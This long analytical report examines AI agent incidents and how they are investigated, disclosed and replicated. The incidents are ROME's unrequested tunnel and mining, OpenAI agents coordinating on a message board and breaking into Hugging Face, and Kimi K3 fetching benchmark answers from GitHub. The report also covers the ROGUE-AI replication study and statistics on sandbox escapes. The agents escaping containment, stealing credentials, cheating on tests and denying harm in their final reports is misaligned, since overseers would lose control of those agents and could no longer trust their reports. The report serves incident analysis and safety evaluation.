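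The investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model overlooked data, invented differences between datasets, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying but weren't confident that they would have. They trust their conclusions less than they would for an incident simple enough to investigate by hand. The ROME incident might be that simple, if it involved few enough episodes.

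### The victim as a second witness

METR depended on data from OpenAI, but Hugging Face had gathered its own. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about activity on OpenAI's systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

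Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI had been in touch a few days earlier, but only to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI. The company did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

The match between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records is strong evidence because each company collected its records before it knew of the other's part in the incident. Hugging Face also had no reason to protect OpenAI. Together the records establish that the break-in happened, when it happened and whose agents were responsible. The records are not completely independent, since Hugging Face rebuilt the sequence of actions partly from logs that the agents left in a sandbox they used.

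Hugging Face, the victim, first tried to analyse the logs with hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also meant the analysis did not send the stolen credentials outside the company.

ROME has no known outside victim. Whoever ran the machine at the other end of its tunnel may have a record of the connection, but nobody has come forward. The closest thing to independent evidence comes from the firewall of Alibaba's own cloud business. When an agent misuses only its developer's computers, the project team may hold the only records.

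### Early warnings and late disclosures

OpenAI had much of the evidence before the attack but did not act on it in time. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm led security staff to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity crashed the package service, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline and fixed the flaws they knew about. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

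OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The incident response leaders had not realised that the agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered. The ROME team also first treated its alerts as an ordinary security problem. In both cases the logs were useful only once somebody considered that the agents might be responsible.

Disclosure was quick once outsiders were affected. The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face announced this five days later, and OpenAI admitted responsibility ten days after the break-in, two days after its own alarm. The events of May apparently became public only in early August, when OpenAI described them at the Black Hat security conference. An internal team had noticed some of them about ten weeks earlier. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have published them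 if the agents had never attacked Hugging Face.

A developer can easily release an open-weight model's weights within ten weeks. ROME's developers released theirs about twelve days after posting their paper.

### Kimi K3 and the single outside witness

Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed the open-weight model Kimi K3, disclosed nothing about the incident involving it. Frontier Security, a US cybersecurity startup, announced on 6 August 2026 that the model had escaped a test environment, and The Standard carried the claim from Reuters. The original source is a post by Frontier, which Wired reported first, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, also gave interviews.

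*A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the post at length. Kimi was supposed to solve a security exercise. It checked which websites it could reach and found that the sandbox blocked most but not GitHub. It then downloaded the benchmark's official files and read the solution. Frontier had not meant to allow internet access, but the sandbox's settings permitted some connections for software maintenance, including to GitHub.

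Kimi used a connection that the settings allowed and did not attack anyone, so "escape" is a strong word for what happened. It behaved much like the coding agents that Microsoft, Huawei and Xiaomi researchers found looking up published fixes, and less like an agent opening a tunnel.

Frontier had built the sandbox with Inspect, free testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute, which was not involved in the test, called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible", according to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026). It also told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2026), that Frontier had offered no evidence and that the problems came from how the company had configured the tool. The dispute is about who was to blame for the open connection, and in the statements quoted, the institute did not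 deny that Kimi had downloaded the answers. Moonshot had no immediate comment.

None of the press reports cites anyone outside Frontier who has examined the logs. The OECD's monitor has an entry on the incident, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), but its machine-written description is based on the same claim and wrongly places the test in the UK. A separate government evaluation published by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts when told to. This is evidence of the model's skill but doesn't show what it did in Frontier's sandbox.

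Singer also concluded more broadly that Kimi lacks the internal restraint of other models. To support this, Frontier would need to test those models in the same sandbox with GitHub accessible. The press reports mention no such comparison, and Frontier warned that other capable models would probably find the same shortcut.

An outside tester's account can be just as hard to check as the developer's, even though the tester has no reason to protect the developer. Frontier has less excuse than Alibaba for withholding logs, because it ran a public benchmark on a public model. The commands Kimi issued would probably fit on a page, and publishing them would let readers see whether it searched for the answers or found them by accident.

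### The three disclosures compared

| | ROME | Kimi K3 | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open; released after the first version of the paper | Open; already public when Frontier tested the model | Closed |
| Source | The developers | An outside tester | The victim, then the developer, then invited investigators |
| Form | Two paragraphs in a pre-print | A company post and press interviews | Public notices, a technical report and an independent report |
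| Access to the records | The developers only, as far as is known | The tester only, as far as is known | OpenAI; METR's investigators for part of the period; Hugging Face for its own systems |
| Corroboration | None published | None published; AISI disputes who was at fault | Hugging Face's matching records and METR's reading of the transcripts |
| Time from event to disclosure | Unknown, because the authors give no date | Unknown, because press reports give no test date | 5 days for the victim and 10 for OpenAI; about ten weeks for the events in May |

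ROME's developers could narrow the gap without a new law by inviting two or three investigators to read the episodes in question, everything the agent had read, and a record of which model answered each request. Alibaba Cloud could give the investigators its firewall records directly, so they wouldn't have to rely on the project team's selection. This is possible only if somebody kept the logs, and about a year after the paper appeared, nobody outside Alibaba knows whether they still exist.

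## Whether outsiders can reproduce a reported incident

A laboratory that can't see a developer's logs can still try to reproduce a reported incident. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) at Texas A&M University did this for 96 publicly reported incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They rebuilt each incident offline with invented data and tested whether current models repeated the reported mistake. They call their system ROGUE-AI.

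Security researchers have long checked reports of software flaws by reproducing them. An earlier system, CVE-Genie, automatically reproduced 428 of 841 published flaws. Unlike a software exploit, an incident involving an AI agent depends on the model's choices. An agent may delete a database in one run but not the next, or do damage only because the task encourages it. One harmful run in a rebuilt environment is therefore weak evidence of the cause, so ROGUE-AI adds repeated runs and a control.

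### A report as a causal claim

Wang and colleagues divide each report into five parts: the agent's task T, the environment E, the hazard H that the report's authors blame, the harmful action a*, and the harm h. Their main example is Replit's coding agent, which deleted SaaStr's live production database in July 2025 during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything.

In the rebuilt version, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search in a demo application. The tests use the same database as the live site, which is documented in a project file. Running the tests recreates one of the database's tables, which wipes 1,206 live records. The hazard is the shared database, the action is running the tests, and the harm is the lost records.

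The researchers also build a matched control, a second version that differs only in lacking the suspected cause. In the Replit control, the tests use a temporary database. The agent has just as much reason to run them, but doing so destroys nothing. For a model M, the effect of the hazard is

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)].

The estimated effect is the probability of harm when the experimenter puts the hazard in, minus the probability when the experimenter leaves it out. The models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, so the estimated effect is about 0.5. After each session, a program checks the files and database to determine whether harm occurred. The agent's own account doesn't count because it can be unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

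A replication has to meet five conditions:

- **Reachable hazard.** Some course of action must be able to cause the harm in the incident version. A script that behaves recklessly checks this.
- **Harm needs the hazard.** No course of action may cause the harm in the control. The same reckless script has to finish there without damage.
- **Minimal difference.** The files, tools and prompts of the two versions may differ only in the hazard. A program compares them.
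- **Natural path.** An agent doing the task in an ordinary way must come across the hazard, with no stronger inducement than the report describes. For Replit, running the tests to check a fix is ordinary. A model from a different company than the builder's walks through the task to confirm this.
- **Fidelity to the report.** Every element must come from the report or a primary source. Neutral defaults fill the gaps, and the builder may not add a rule, a hint or any pressure.

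If a replication meets the first three conditions, the difference in harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in the rebuilt version. The natural path and fidelity conditions determine whether the rebuilt version resembles the original event. They are also harder to check. Outsiders can use a program to compare two folders, but they can't compare the rebuilt environment with the original because nobody outside the company has seen it.

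Wang and colleagues call a replication supported if the incident version causes significantly more harm than the control, after a correction for the number of tests. They call it suggestive if harm occurs but the result falls short of that standard, and not reproduced if no incident session causes harm. A failure to reproduce is weak evidence of safety, because even if none of 15 sessions causes harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 20%.

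### From 253 reports to 108 replications

AI agents searched the web and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Other agents then checked each record against the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own post-mortem. They confirmed 168 records without changes and corrected 76, usually in a number, a date or a model's name. They could not confirm 7, and the sources contradicted 2. In one of those two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

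A record is confirmed if it matches the best available source, which may be the company's own account. For ROME, the record would be checked only against the two paragraphs in *Let It Flow*.

Of the verified incidents, 199 met the study's rules. The researchers sorted them into 38 classes by setting and cause, and built 108 replications that cover every class. They then ran five models three times each in the incident and control versions. The share of incident sessions that ended in harm was 18% for GPT-5.6-luna, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 25% for GPT-5.6-sol, 31% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 33% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only open-weight model of the five. In control sessions, the share was at most 1%.

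The average hides a good deal of variation, as in the Replit case. GPT-5.6-luna deleted the records in none of 60 further sessions, GPT-5.6-sol in none of three, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three, so Gemini and DeepSeek must account for most of the deletions. When the researchers ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside commercial coding products, both stopped to ask permission because of the code freeze. Someone who tested only OpenAI's models would have concluded that the Replit report did not reproduce.

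Across the whole study, though, the choice of model mattered much less than the situation. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, compared with 2% for differences between models. Replicating an incident therefore depends mostly on reproducing its environment, which is difficult for ROME because the ROME paper barely describes the environment.

Once a replication produces harm reliably, researchers can test why. Wang and colleagues took the cases that each model repeated most often and changed one element at a time. When a note after each tool output named the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. When the note gave only the fact, the model caused harm in 58% of sessions. With a neutral note of equal length, all five models caused harm in at least 83%. The agents had mostly missed the danger while working on their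 task. In 164 harmful sessions of two models, the agent never named the hazard in its own text before acting.

The same approach could show whether an agent like ROME's mined as a means to an end, but someone would first have to get an agent to mine without being asked.

### Where the 89% comes from

Wang and colleagues' main result is that they reproduced the reported harm in 89% of replications. With the five current models, they reproduced it in only 57 of 108 (53%). Of those, 32 were classed as supported and 23 as suggestive, and the other 2 had no finished control session. The remaining 51 replications produced no harm.

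AI agents then read the transcripts of those 51 and judged whether the model or the rebuilt environment had prevented the harm. If they judged it was the model, older or weaker models tried the same replication, and they reproduced 23 without any change to it. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, repeated a mistaken cryptocurrency transfer of $441,000. If they judged it was the environment, a builder revised it and the models tried again, which reproduced another 16. Some of these only needed more turns. Others needed a product detail that the original report had left out, such as an interface that automatically loads an image from the attacker's server and so leaks data without a click.

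Adding those 39 to the first 57 gives 96 of 108, or 89%.

In each revision, a builder could only remove something the report lacked, restore something it contained, or allow more turns, and the control received the same change. On five of the revised replications, GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in at least half of the incident sessions and in none of 100 control sessions. But a single harmful session by any model counted as a reproduction, and revisions continued until one occurred or no permitted change remained, so the process could only raise the total. The 89% is the share of reports for which at least one model caused the harm in at least one version consistent with the report. The figure of 32 of 108 is a closer measure of how many reports the study confirmed with current models, although with three sessions per model, only large effects could reach significance.

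The 12 failed replications are the most relevant to ROME. In seven, the report gave the destructive command but little of the preceding session, so the builder had to guess the rest. In the other five, no model took the reported step. Three of these five were containment incidents from developers' own evaluations, in which the agent had to do something its task gave it no reason to do, such as reaching a machine outside the test. As reported, ROME's task gave it no reason to open its tunnel either.

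### The Hugging Face message board

The researchers also tried to reproduce part of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. An offline test can't recreate the flaws in OpenAI's systems that let the agents out, so the researchers tested only the earlier step, in which isolated agents began to coordinate on a channel that nobody had assigned to them.

The experiment used 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers. Half of the agents could not finish their task because they lacked their decryption key. According to a note in their workspace, another agent had received it by mistake. A line in the configuration listed a shared message board, and no rule forbade its use. The first request for a key appeared after 62 seconds. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted a request and all 35 read other agents' posts. In the control, the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, and none of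 the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

This is good evidence that a visible shared channel and an impossible task can be enough to start such behaviour, even in a model from a different company. When an explicit rule prohibited messaging, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. But that run also included a sentence about scoring that isn't in the original reports, so its rate isn't comparable with the first run's.

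In the replication, agents only got as far as asking for help. No agent with a key opened the board, so none shared a key. The replication also gave the agents a working board and told them where it was, whereas one of OpenAI's agents started the original, according to the researchers' own summary. The replication therefore didn't test whether agents would start a board on their own initiative, which is arguably the most worrying part of the event.

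### How far to trust a rebuilt incident

In this study, language models found and labelled the reports, built the environments and reviewed one another's builds, at an average cost of $3.28 per replication. People stepped in only when the agents could not settle a case. Wang and colleagues limited the risk of relying on models by having a different company's model review each build and by using ordinary code to decide whether harm had occurred. These safeguards do more to make the count of harmful sessions reliable than to ensure that the replications resemble the original incidents.

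The reviewers erred on the strict side. In a test on 26 builds, they rejected all 8 faulty ones but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. However, a Claude agent had decided which builds were faulty, so this result too depends on one model's judgment of others. An audit also found that seven replications already counted as successes, including five of the supported ones, had no control that differed only in the hazard, so part of the measured effect may come from something else.

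In the most informative check, GPT-5.6-sol reconstructed 11 incidents from their records without seeing the first versions, and the researchers ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets. The overall rates of harm were close, at 11 of 30 incident sessions in the new versions and 11 of 33 in the old, with no harm in either set of controls. But only 6 of the 11 incidents had the same result in both versions, either repeating in both or in neither.

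The study's results are therefore more reliable for agents in general than for any single incident. Two people who carefully reconstruct an incident from the same record can reach opposite conclusions, because each has to invent the details the record omits. With only three sessions per version, the results also depend heavily on chance. A laboratory that wanted to test one report, such as ROME's, would need several independent reconstructions and many more runs of each.

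A supported replication shows that the blamed cause can produce the harm in the models tested. Even a perfect score wouldn't establish that it did so in the original event, where a different cause might have had the same result. In the Replit rebuild, the agent destroys the records by running tests, but Wang and colleagues say the original task seemed to need a change to the database. Both routes require the agent to have access to live data, and the experiment doesn't show which one the Replit agent took.

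Failed replications are just as hard to interpret, largely because incident reports leave out important details. Wang and colleagues found that reports seldom give the model's version, its system prompt, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful action. METR graded 24 incidents from public sources for its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and notes that limited public material made many of them harder to grade and interpret.

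Open weights help with one practical obstacle to reproducing an incident, because nobody can impose a provider's safety filter on a downloaded model. When the researchers tried to add Claude Sonnet 5.5 to the study, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in the incident version of 30 replications.

### Why ROME falls outside the method

Two of the study's rules exclude ROME's incident. Wang and colleagues leave out events on research prototypes and any incident that takes model training to reproduce. The second rule reflects the study's method, in which ROGUE-AI takes a finished model and changes its surroundings. The ROME team, however, attributes the incident to the training itself. To test that claim, an experimenter would have to keep the surroundings fixed and compare the model just before RL with the same model afterwards.

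The natural path condition is also hard to meet. The ROME team states that no task required tunnelling or mining, so an agent doing its work normally should never do either. A test builder could give the agent a reason, such as a security audit of a server with suspicious processor use, but that reason wouldn't come from *Let It Flow*.

The right control also depends on which explanation is being tested. On LessWrong, a commenter in the thread *sfv's Shortform* suspected a malicious software package, because a reverse tunnel is almost useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba Cloud but very useful to an outside attacker. This reasoning holds only if whoever opened the tunnel had a purpose, and an agent trying commands without much sense might not have had one. But the team could test the suspicion simply, without a model, by installing the same packages in a clean sandbox and watching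 for outgoing connections. If the tunnel still opens, the package was responsible.

An outsider can't reproduce the incident without knowing which packages each sandbox had. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *The Bitter Lesson of Building Agentic RL in Terminal Environments*, a summary of the team's own blog post, describes how the team deliberately varied package versions, download sites and settings to make the agent more robust. If one of those versions or sites was infected, only some runs would have triggered alerts, which would fit the irregular pattern in the ROME report. The variation also means there was no single sandbox configuration to copy.

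### What a ROME replication would need

| What a replicator needs | Why | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint that misbehaved | The released model has had further training, including safety training | No |
| The same model just before RL | It is the matched control for the claim that RL was the cause | No; only more distant relatives in the Qwen3 family |
| The tasks and their tests | The agent has to face the same situations | The roughly 2,000 RL tasks, apparently not; 200 tasks from the team's benchmark, yes |
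| The reward and training method | They determine which behaviour RL strengthens | Described in the paper; much of the software is public |
| The sandbox configuration | It determines what the agent could reach | The software is public; the settings during the incident are not |
| The starting point of each episode | Some commands may have come from another model | No |
| The number of affected attempts | It shows how many runs a fair test requires | No |

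Outsiders can get more of what they need to reproduce an incident here than they can for most closed models. Alibaba's *Overview* of ROCK, the program that manages the sandboxes, describes it as open source. ROLL, the training software, also has an open licence.

But the public software doesn't include everything needed to repeat ROME's training. ROME's developers used their own method, Interaction-Perceptive Agentic Policy Optimization (IPA), which isn't among the algorithms Alibaba lists on ROLL's project page. An outsider may have to implement IPA from the equations in *Let It Flow*.

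IPA divides an attempt into chunks, each of which usually ends when the agent calls a tool. Every chunk then receives a share of the final reward:

G_k = γ^Δ × R_final,

where Δ is the number of chunks between chunk k and the end of the attempt, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Suppose that γ is 0.95 and the agent opens a tunnel 20 chunks before the end of an attempt that passes its tests. The tunnel would get 0.95^20, or about 36%, of the credit given to the last step, although it contributed nothing. Training could therefore reinforce a useless action by accident, and how strongly it did so would depend on γ and on how often the action occurred in successful attempts. A replication with a different reward might never show the behaviour, even if the ROME team is right about the cause.

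IPA also makes it harder to tell who issued the commands. On hard tasks, the system can replay the opening chunks of a successful attempt, taken from either the model's own earlier attempts or a teacher model, and let the model in training continue from there. An RL episode can thus contain commands that ROME didn't choose. If one such opening had included the tunnel command, the system would have run it again every time it reused the opening, and the alerts would have recurred across runs. The team doesn't report any such case, but it could check whether the suspicious commands came before or after the model took over.

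The network settings matter just as much, because a replication with the network closed would test the firewall rather than the agent. The team discarded candidate RL tasks that relied on outside services with rate limits or blocked addresses, which suggests that at least some sandboxes could reach the internet while the team was selecting tasks. It is unknown how freely they could do so during the incident.

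The last item in the table would take the team very little effort to supply. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, the developers tracked how often the agent used each command, and removed tasks or went back to an earlier version when a command's use suddenly spiked. If they were already tracking this at the time of the incident, they may be able to count the attempts that used SSH. Without that number, a laboratory can't tell whether a thousand runs without the behaviour contradict the report or are what it should expect if the behaviour is rare.

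### What an outsider could still try

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to replicate ROME's incident, although the weights have been public for almost eleven months. The simplest experiment would be to run the released model and a Qwen3 model of the same size on the 200 public benchmark tasks, in a sandbox with an idle GPU and a monitored route to a dummy server that accepts tunnels. The result would be hard to interpret, though. The team wrote those tasks to work without outside networks, so the agent would have little need to connect to anything. If neither model opened a tunnel, ROME's later safety training could be the reason it didn't. If only ROME opened one, the cause could be any part of its training, not necessarily RL.

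A new training run would be a better test of the team's explanation. Without Alibaba's help, a laboratory could train any open-weight model with ROLL on its own tasks, log every outgoing connection, and save checkpoints during training. The model from before RL would be a matched control. If unrequested tunnels or mining appeared only in the later checkpoints, and the laboratory had ruled out infected packages, this would show that RL can produce the behaviour. The run would cost far more than a ROGUE-AI replication, which costs $3.28, and a run without this behaviour would be weak evidence about ROME, since the model, tasks and reward would all be different.

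Outsiders could run a much more direct test if the team released both the checkpoint that misbehaved and the version of ROME from just before RL, along with a few of the affected tasks and their sandbox settings. The team could replace any internal addresses with dummy ones to avoid exposing Alibaba's network.

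## What tests before release can and cannot detect

Outsiders would need Alibaba's help to reproduce ROME's incident, but a developer can test a finished agent without reproducing any incident. The developer gives the agent tasks and tools and records what it does.

### Who tests open-weight models, and when

OpenAI ran one of the most thorough tests of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that malicious users could retrain the model, so a developer should test the changes they could realistically make. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss (trained it further) to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats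 and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises.

Even after this training, gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High risk level. Another open-weight model already did about as well on most of the biology tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached the High level. Outside experts reviewed the method, but OpenAI's researchers did the training and testing, and the company kept the fine-tuned versions private.

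These tests measured what someone could make gpt-oss do. They were not designed to measure how often the model does something nobody requested, which is the worry about ROME.

Governments have often tested open-weight models only after their release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, after Moonshot released it on the 6th. CAISI (2026) also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the result on 1 May. These evaluations partly serve to compare American and Chinese models. The US Commerce Secretary used NIST's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Tests after release can still warn users, but they come too late to affect the release.

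Kimi K3 was an exception because outsiders tested it before its weights were public. Moonshot offered the model through its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, appeared on 23 July. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only a few cybersecurity tests. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program through any of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, whereas the leading models did so with 20 on average. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot released the weights anyway, which is defensible given how far the model trailed the leaders. But the institutes tested what Kimi K3 could do when instructed. Frontier Security found only after the weights were public that the model would fetch a benchmark's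 answers from GitHub.

Moonshot AI used the same staged release for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on 24 October 2026 that the model was available through the company's servers and that the weights would follow by 4 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the safety measures. Because the two versions were otherwise similar, the comparison is good evidence that removing cyberattack material from training had some effect.

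It is unclear whether anyone outside Moonshot used the eleven days for safety tests. Before the weights appeared, anyone with an account could give the hosted model tasks, although they could not retrain it or inspect its parameters. Maier (2026) therefore goes too far in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* by claiming that nobody outside the company could check its figures until then. In early December, the security company Gray Swan published results for K3.1 Pro in a new public tracker. Hidden malicious instructions succeeded in 64.7% of cases, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. A test like this doesn't need the weights, so an outsider could have run it in October.

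Some tests require access to a model's weights. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* used a copy of the model that the company ran on its own machines. Few independent testers can afford to do the same, because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A university laboratory could run ROME, which has 30 billion.

### How many clean runs it takes

A test that finds nothing excludes only behaviour that is fairly common. If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is

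(1 − p)^n.

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs will all be clean is (1 − p)^n. Testers conventionally exclude a rate if this chance is below 5%. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 clean runs, a tester can exclude rates above about 1%. Excluding a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 clean runs. A test of 1,000 runs would have only about a 10% chance of catching it.

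If an agent causes an incident once in 10,000 tasks, users who together give it a million tasks can expect about 100 incidents. A training run of a million trajectories would also contain about 100. Training is therefore a much larger experiment than any test a developer is likely to run afterwards, and the developer has already paid for it. The comparison is less exact for ROME, because other models produced many of its million trajectories and ROME itself kept changing during RL. Still, it would not be surprising if a problem appeared in training but not in a thousand careful tests.

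The developer also has to notice the event. If its monitoring catches half of all violations, it needs twice as many clean runs, or about 60,000, to exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000. The ROME team's training charts showed nothing unusual while the firewall was raising alarms, so a team with only the charts could have finished the run without recording an incident.

### When repeated runs add little

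The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, which isn't true when the same task is repeated many times. Suppose that one task in 1,000 provokes the agent, and that the agent misbehaves in a tenth of its attempts at that task. The average rate is again 1 in 10,000. A tester who runs 30,000 different tasks once each, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. A tester who picks 200 tasks at random, the number in the ROME team's public benchmark, and runs each 150 times also does 30,000 runs but has only an 18% chance, because there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 tasks provokes the agent.

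Misbehaviour does seem to cluster like this. In the ROGUE-AI study, the situation explained far more of the variation in harm than the choice of model did. The agents behind the Hugging Face break-in are another example. OpenAI's benchmark had 898 tasks, of which no model had ever solved 198. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, calculates from this how much more likely an unsolved task was to come up there than a solved one:

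(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

Removing the apparently impossible tasks from the benchmark would also have removed most of the misbehaviour. Reasoning effort mattered too. Across the seven levels OpenAI tested, the share of agents using the board was about zero at the lowest three and about 7% at the highest, so tests run only at low effort would have missed the behaviour.

Agents' escapes are also not independent when the agents share something. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of escaping its sandbox. If the escapes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63%. If the agents read one another's notes, or all install the same infected package, that chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100% under Bouke's limits. Testing one agent at a time can't narrow that range.

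### Attempts and escapes

Even a large and varied test can mislead if it counts only successful violations, because the count depends on the sandbox as well as the agent. Bouke's model separates the two. It treats a run as a series of steps, such as tool calls. At each step the agent may finish the task, stop safely by giving up or asking a person, escape, or carry on. An escape is any action that has an effect outside what the operator allowed. The chance of an escape at a given step is

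e = a × b,

where a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and b is the chance that the environment lets the attempt through. If the environment blocks the attempt, the run continues and the agent may try again. When these chances stay constant, the probability that a run of up to K steps ends in an escape is

F = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K],

where h is the chance that the run ends at any given step, whether by completion, safe stop or escape.

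Take an invented agent with a limit of 50 steps. At each step it has a 4% chance of finishing, a 1% chance of stopping safely and a 2% chance of trying something out of scope. Put this agent in two different sandboxes:

| | Tight sandbox | Loose sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an out-of-scope attempt gets through (b) | 0.1% | 50% |
| Out-of-scope attempts in 1,000 runs | about 370 | about 320 |
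| Escapes in 1,000 runs | 0.4 on average | about 160 |

In the tight sandbox, a tester who counts only escapes has about a 69% chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs, and might then report that the agent is well behaved. A user who installs the agent on a computer with an open internet connection could see 160 escapes in the same number of runs. Counting the blocked attempts would have revealed the problem, since the tight sandbox recorded hundreds of them.

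The gap is just as wide in some real tests. Bouke cites one study in which an agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. Another study recorded no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs, but the test software blocked the prohibited tools, so on Bouke's reading a violation could not have appeared however often the agents tried. If so, the result does not support the upper limit of about 0.4% on the violation rate that the rule of three would otherwise give. In the same study, the agents probed the rules more often when they reasoned harder.

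A safe way to stop matters for a similar reason. Under the model, an agent that can't finish its task and never gives up will eventually escape, provided it keeps trying and the environment sometimes lets an attempt through. When one experiment let GPT-5 pass contradictory programming tasks to a person, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. Bouke notes that this may be because the agent stopped more often or because the new option changed its behaviour in other ways. Either way, a test without a working exit may overstate how often an agent misbehaves when it has one. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried seven more times before its incident.

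Treating the chances as constant is a simplification. An agent that has been blocked three times may try harder or give up, and its chance of success depends on what it tries. Neither factor depends only on the agent or only on the sandbox, because an agent also makes more attempts where it sees an opening. But a developer can start to separate the two factors by adding one column to its log.

### What published tests and incident reports leave out

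Few evaluations score blocked attempts separately from successful ones. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agents published between January 2025 and September 2026, and found that 11 clearly did so and another 12 did so partly. Only 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and 79 grouped agents that ran out of steps with agents that failed. Readers therefore can't tell from most published scores whether an agent behaved well or was prevented from behaving badly.

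One person read these papers first, and a second reader checked a sample of 30. They agreed about three-quarters of the time on distinctions such as whether an attempt was blocked or succeeded, so the figure of 11 could be off by a few. Counting every partial case would bring the total to 23, still fewer than a quarter of the evaluations.

Bouke also audited 22 incidents. In 20 of them the environment allowed an effect outside the permitted scope, and the other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside the sandbox. Open outgoing connections played a part in 19. The 20 cases show that permissive environments are common among known incidents, but not that bad sandboxes cause most incidents, because people rarely write incident reports about attempts that a sandbox blocked. As Bouke acknowledges, a report written after a successful action records only the attempt that worked, so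 the audit can't show how often agents made attempts that failed.

Bouke's table of incidents leaves out ROME, and Bouke's paper gives no reason. The ROME paper seems to qualify, because it falls within the audit's dates and Bouke accepts a developer's own report as a primary source. Leaving it out makes little difference to the totals. The firewall flagged attempts to probe the internal network as well as a tunnel that worked, but the ROME paper, like the other reports, gives no count of either.

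Twelve of the 22 incidents happened during evaluations, so testing an agent can itself cause harm. In July 2026, agents in one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests acted against real people, and AISI paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of test runs and a review of how AISI designs them. These changes were sensible, but they also lower b. If AISI counted only escapes, the next model would look safer than the last even if it tried to escape just as often.

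### The version people actually run

Testing the released weights is the right way to protect users, who will never run ROME's early checkpoints. To find out whether the retraining worked, the developer also has to run the same tests on the version that misbehaved. This is easiest during training, when the checkpoints still exist. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes tracking signs of misbehaviour from one training step to the next and using them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

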